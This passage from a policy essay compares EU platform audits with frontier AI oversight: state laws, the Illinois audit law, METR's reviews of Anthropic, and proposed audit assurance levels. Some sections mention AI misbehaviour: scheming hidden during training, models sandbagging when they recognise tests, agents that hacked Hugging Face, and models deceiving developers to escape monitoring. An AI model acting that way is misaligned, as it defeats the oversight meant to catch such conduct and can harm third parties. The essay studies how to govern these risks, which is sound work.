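The law defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Election manipulation falls outside this definition because it injures nobody, even when it leads a court to annul an election, as in Romania.

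The summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill. The final law requires developers to explain how they use outside assessors, but it does not require them to use any. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, though he does not mention audits there.

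Each company writes the framework it has to follow, so it has a reason to promise little. Mowshowitz relays a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic supplemented its safety policy with a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework", and that this framework has no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally. Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility. Platforms that signed up to fewer measures in the Code of Conduct on Disinformation gained a similar advantage in their audits.

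New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025. Lawmakers then amended it to follow California's law closely, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Lawmakers dropped a yearly independent audit that was in an early draft. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out elections.

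Both laws may be short-lived. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress that, according to Mowshowitz, would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model.

### Government access before release

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, because the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

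Access to models before release could in principle stop a harm before it reaches voters, which a DSA audit cannot do. But The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone tests for election manipulation. Such testing would also be awkward under this arrangement, because the officials who saw the results would work for one of the candidates or parties.

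Companies have also made promises to the White House about outside checks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an accord on superintelligence whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The clearest example of such a check is the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic regularly reports on the risks of its own models. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August 2026 report covers three threats, which do not include elections: misalignment (when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

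The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which includes passages withheld from the public. Anthropic could veto their review or black out any part of it, but it removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions.

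They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and much less because of the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some of the withheld examples also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

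Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the company's conclusion but rejected much of the support for it, a result that a DSA audit opinion could not easily express. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February report had likewise found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. If auditors had treated election assessments this way, they could have agreed that a platform's risk was probably medium and still objected that the platform had no evidence for saying so.

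The reviewers' access grew in October, when Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. This is a stricter standard than the DSA's, which lets the audited company pay the auditor.

The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. For the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and listed what it could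 not discuss. The deeper access probably produced a better-informed judgement, but readers have to take more of it on trust.

One evaluator can also apply the same approach to several companies, which the DSA's auditors have not done. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that these companies use internally.

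The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that any of this should be called auditing yet. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify. Her objection is weaker for persuasion, because an evaluator could use a method that already works, the randomised experiment, to measure how far a model shifts opinion when told to persuade. Predicting what happens outside the experiment would be harder, because few people discuss elections with a chatbot.

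### The regimes side by side

The table sets the DSA beside the rules and arrangements for frontier developers as of December 2026.

| Regime | Who is covered | What triggers an assessment | Who checks it | What is published | Maximum penalty | Does it include election manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Services with 45 million monthly EU users | Each year; launches with a critical impact | Audit firm paid by the company; the Commission | Assessment, audit and reply, with redactions | 6% of turnover | Yes |
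| AI Act and its Code | Developers of the most capable models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Release of a model, then updates | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office | Summaries, where necessary | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Yes, if specific to advanced models |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, mostly those with revenue over $500 million | New or substantially changed model; internal use | No outside assessor required; the state can sue | Framework and a report on each model | $1 million per violation | No |
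| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | No outside assessor required; a state office | Much the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| US access before release | Developers that agree | Planned release | Federal government | Nothing about the framework so far | None in the order | Unknown |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement | The company's risk reports | METR | The review; Anthropic may redact | None | No |

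For a company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million under the DSA and €300 million under the AI Act. California could seek $1 million per violation, which such a company takes in within an hour. The state laws therefore have to work mainly by making companies publish information, and they do not require companies to publish anything about elections.

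## What frontier AI rules should copy, change or avoid

From 2028, Illinois will require frontier AI developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York does. The auditor will check whether the company follows the rules on frameworks for managing catastrophic risk in a law signed on 6 July 2026 (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Cooley (2026) compares this duty to the DSA's audits. The Illinois audits will not cover elections, because the law defines catastrophic risk much as California's does.

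In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose more ambitious audits, in which outside experts with deep access to confidential information would examine a developer's systems, computing hardware and internal decisions. The risks covered include large-scale disinformation. Miles Brundage heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes such audits, so he has a stake in the idea, but the paper also describes at length how audits have failed in other industries.

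### Assessing a system before launch

The duty to assess a feature before launch is the part of the DSA most worth copying, because it can prevent a harm that a later audit could only document. Albert cites TikTok's withdrawal of its TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU as an example of what can happen when a platform overlooks this duty.

The undefined term "critical impact" has weakened the duty for platforms. Developers reasonably object that they cannot fully review every update, but small changes can matter. Brundage and colleagues point out that a new tool, a looser filter or different instructions can change how a system behaves even when the model stays the same. The tests of Grok's guidelines on X are an example.

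A law could require a full assessment when a company releases a new model or launches an existing one in a new setting, such as a social network. For smaller changes, the company would only have to rerun a fixed set of automated tests, including questions about voting and political parties.

Outside evaluators also need more time, since they often get only days or a few weeks with a model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outsiders to examine earlier versions of a model during training, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Apollo argues that a model may show signs of scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend) partway through training, and that later training may hide the signs without removing the cause. Such a review would run alongside training, so it need not delay the release.

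### How often to check

Yearly audits suit aspects of a company that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release and whether staff feel free to report problems. Fixed dates also prevent a company from putting off an awkward review.

Yearly audits suit AI models badly. xAI replaced Grok 4 after four months, so an audit could describe a model that nobody uses any more. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to match their timing to the pace of change, with regular reviews of management, extra reviews after releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of the system's behavior. Each audit conclusion would state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. For elections, one condition could be that voters are using the chatbot version the auditor tested.

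Continuous monitoring costs more and brings the auditor closer to the company, which could make the auditor less independent. For elections, a short retest before each national vote would be cheaper.

### Reach or capability

Neither the DSA's user count nor the computing thresholds in frontier AI rules measure what a model can do. Brundage and colleagues would instead cover systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best.

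A definition based on last year's best performance tracks danger more closely than one based on training computation, which misses gains from giving a model more computing power when it answers. But companies would find it harder to predict whether the definition covers their models, because they can count their own computation but cannot know how their rivals' next models will score. The definition would also cover very few systems if progress slowed, since last year's best performance would then be close to this year's.

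Capability is the better trigger for rules on help with weapons, because one malicious user is enough to cause harm. Election harm depends more on reach. Even a mediocre chatbot with millions of users can misinform thousands of them about postal voting, and a highly persuasive one changes no votes if nobody uses it. Rules that cover both kinds of harm therefore need a capability threshold and a reach threshold, and should apply to any company that meets either one.

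Because a single EU-wide user count suits national elections poorly, the threshold for election duties could instead be a share of each country's voters.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Illinois law would probably let a developer replace a critical auditor, as X did. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, though it bars financial interests between them and payments that depend on the audit's result.

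Defenders of this arrangement can point to financial auditing, where outsiders have long examined very sensitive information for paying clients. But the best-known warning comes from the same industry, where Arthur Andersen failed to stop the fraud that destroyed the energy company Enron. Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting. The DSA's limits on consulting address only part of that problem.

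The table compares the main alternatives.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA and Illinois | Developer | Developer | The developer can replace a critical auditor |
| Licensed auditors | Developer, from an approved list | Developer | The developer can still pick the mildest firm on the list |
| Assigned auditors | Regulator | Developer | The regulator may favour firms that share its views |
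| Pooled fees | Regulator or independent body | All developers together | A body close to the industry could protect it |
| Insurers | Insurer | Insurer | Insurers care only about losses they have to cover |
| State testing institute | Government | Taxpayers | Staff shortages and political pressure |

American lawmakers are considering the licensing option. The draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, would make large developers hire auditors certified by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing centre, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Its sponsors later introduced the audit part as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar scheme. Licensing would keep out incompetent firms, but it would not have stopped X, because BDO, an established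 audit firm, would presumably have had a licence.

Insurers have a financial interest in judging risk accurately, which makes them good candidates to pay for audits of security or dangerous accidents. They would be less useful for elections, because a voter who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot rarely has a claim that an insurer would have to pay.

Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a payment model, because there is little evidence, but they call for urgent research. Brundage has since suggested pooled funding, or a rule that companies "can pay but not select", according to MINT Research. The record of platform audits supports that rule most directly, since it would have kept X from choosing its next auditor.

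Frequent rotation of auditors, a common remedy in financial auditing, would work poorly here. The specialist organisations that test frontier models probably employ only a few hundred people on this work, so a rule that replaced the auditor every year or two would keep dismissing people who had just learned how a company works. A single term of about four years might be a better compromise. If the developer could not end the term early and the auditor could not renew it, the auditor would have no need to please the developer to keep the contract. The developer would need a right to object to an auditor with a conflict of interest or poor security.

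### Opinions without benchmarks

DSA audits lack agreed benchmarks, and a "positive" opinion does not show whether the auditor tested the service or mainly read documents. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which would show how deeply an auditor looked. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Rough cost | What the audit can miss |
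|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice |
| 2 | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, safety records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Hidden projects, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | All models and company decisions | Several million dollars a year | Very elaborate deception |
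| 4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Unknown methods of evasion |

They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second for the most advanced. In January 2026, they considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

These levels would make audit reports easier to interpret, but they do not define good performance. An Illinois auditor will still check a developer against a framework the developer wrote. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing laws contain few substantive standards. The case against setting benchmarks now is that they may go out of date within months, or that developers will optimise for the test instead of safety.

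Lawmakers can reduce that danger by specifying the result they want and letting auditors choose the tests. Suppose a law required chatbots to answer at least 98% of questions about voting procedures correctly in each of the EU's 24 official languages. If an auditor asked 150 randomly chosen questions in one language and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that the chatbot met the standard in that language. Testing all 24 languages would take 3,600 questions, few enough for a human to check every answer. The auditor could write new questions for every election, so the company could not prepare answers in advance.

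### Silence during investigations

Frontier AI rules should not copy auditors' practice of withholding an opinion because a regulator is already investigating. Albert warns that if auditors also withheld opinions during appeals, compliance with a duty could go without an outside opinion for years.

Lawmakers can address the auditors' fear of liability. Brundage and colleagues propose a limited legal safe harbour for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, as long as the auditor or the developer can still be held liable. They also want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company withholds evidence without a good reason. Under such a rule, X's failure to produce the documents behind its risk assessments could have counted against it.

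An agreement about scope can also prevent an auditor from investigating the most important question. In 2026, OpenAI let three METR researchers investigate how its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to MINT Research, they spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. But the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. A legal audit should let the auditor follow the evidence beyond the original scope.

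### Public reports and researchers' access

Publication has been one of the DSA's more useful features, even though the reports contain few measurements. Because X had to publish its assessments, outsiders could see that none mentioned Grok. The objection is that companies write more cautiously for the public, and that some details would help attackers or competitors.

The DSA gives the Commission the full text of audit reports. DLA Piper notes that the Illinois law gives no state body an explicit right to unredacted audit reports, so the developer decides what both officials and the public see. Other legislators should avoid this gap. They could also adopt a practice from METR's reviews, in which the reviewer reads the full document and states publicly whether the redactions are reasonable.

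Frontier AI rules should give researchers a legal right to data, as the DSA does, but should not copy the DSA's procedure for internal data, which has been slow. The right to public data has produced evidence and led to part of X's fine.

Chatbots produce little public data, so researchers would benefit more from permission to test them without losing their accounts or facing lawsuits than from access to public data. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can promise this without waiting for a new law. A law could require developers to publish yearly totals of election conversations by country and language, so researchers would not have to request them.

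### A supervisor that can fine and test

The Commission based its fines against Temu and AliExpress largely on its own investigations. This is the best argument from platform regulation so far for giving an AI supervisor both the power to fine and the means to run its own tests.

Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes have tested AI models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. The researchers still want private organisations to do most audits, because governments struggle to match industry salaries and one institution should not control all oversight.

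A regulator that relies entirely on others has problems too. The American aviation regulator let Boeing certify 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself before two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Some of that money could pay for staff who can check an auditor's work.

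Election tests need more distance from government than weapons tests do, because officials may prefer a particular winner. A supervisor could fine a developer for skipping or misreporting tests, and leave the testing of political answers to independent organisations. Another safeguard, which the DSA lacks, would be a separate body that inspects the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has done in American financial auditing since the Enron scandal. The new body could repeat a sample of audits and withdraw the credentials of careless firms.

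### Where the comparison with platforms fails

Platform harms are frequent enough for auditors to sample, but the gravest harms that AI models could cause are rare or have never happened. Suppose a model attempts something catastrophic in one of every 10 million tasks. An evaluator would need about 30 million tests without an incident to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10 million. After 10,000 clean tests, the evaluator could rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000. These calculations also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but a capable model might deliberately underperform when it recognises a test.

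Evaluators therefore need other kinds of evidence. They can check whether a model can cause the harm, try to break its safeguards, and examine how the developer responded to warning signs. They also need reports of near misses, which aviation regulators use to find faults before a crash. The earlier text of the Illinois bill requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Incident reports suit rare events better than yearly audits do, but they depend on the company noticing and admitting the event.

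Auditors can sample some election threats, such as wrong answers and slanted summaries, as they would any other platform harm. But a faked confession that spreads three days before a close vote is a rare event, so finding none in the previous year's sample is little evidence that one won't occur.

Audit findings are also harder to act on once people can download a model. A platform can change its recommender system after a critical finding, and a developer can update or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Hacker and colleagues list potential irreversibility among the main features of systemic risk, and downloadable models are a clear example. A yearly audit could still improve the developer's next model, but not the copies already in circulation.

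Rules for downloadable models therefore have to rely mainly on the assessment before release, which should assume that users will remove the safeguards. For its downloadable model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the model more dangerous through further training, and outside experts commented on this and the rest of the company's risk assessment. A similar pre-release test for elections would try to make the model more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with a small downloadable model. The plan by Brundage and colleagues mainly covers models that developers keep on their own servers, so it leaves much of this problem unsolved.

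### Cost, secrets and paperwork

A developer that just meets the Illinois threshold of $500 million in revenue would pay about 0.06 to 0.12% of yearly revenue for a first-level audit and 0.2% for a second-level audit at $1 million, plus the cost of its own staff time. These are modest sums for large companies, but Brundage and colleagues concede that small startups might abandon products if they had to pay for audits. The shortage of qualified auditors is a more serious limit. Sekwenz and colleagues also describe DSA audits as resource-intensive and hard to scale.

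The objection about secrets is partly technical, and a 2026 pilot showed a way to reduce it. AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides data even from the machine's operator. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their questions or the model's answers.

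The pilot had limits. MINT Research reports that the evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, that Google's own services verified the enclave, and that the model was small enough to run on one chip. The partners published no score. The method protects only tests of a model's behaviour, so an auditor who needs training records or internal emails still has to read them, perhaps on the company's premises and without taking notes away.

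Developers also complain about having to file similar documents under several laws. The federal draft would restrict state rules for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The earlier Illinois text has a better solution. It lets a company comply through an equivalent federal regime, but only if that regime also requires independent audits. Without such a condition, a risk can go unassessed under both laws, as may have happened with Grok in the EU.

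Industry resistance to audits is strong but not unanimous. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York lawmakers removed their audit clause after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, while Illinois passed its law despite fierce lobbying that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join.

### Will audits become a formality?

The DSA auditors focused on paperwork and were silent on disputed duties, which gives sceptics plenty of support. Albert adds that a British regulator fined BDO, X's second auditor, £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years in a case unrelated to X. American inspectors have repeatedly criticised financial auditors for ticking boxes and missing larger problems. The public also tends to think an audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less.

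The first audit of X and METR's reviews of Anthropic show that outside experts can criticize the companies they review. But X was free to replace its auditor, and METR reviews Anthropic only because the company allows it. A law would have to protect critical reviewers from being replaced or losing access.

If lawmakers cannot secure that protection, they should fund a supervisor's own tests and incident reporting before they fund audits. A weak audit can do harm as well as waste money. Brundage and colleagues note that a favourable audit can help a developer defend itself in court, so a shallow one could shield a company that had neglected an obvious risk.
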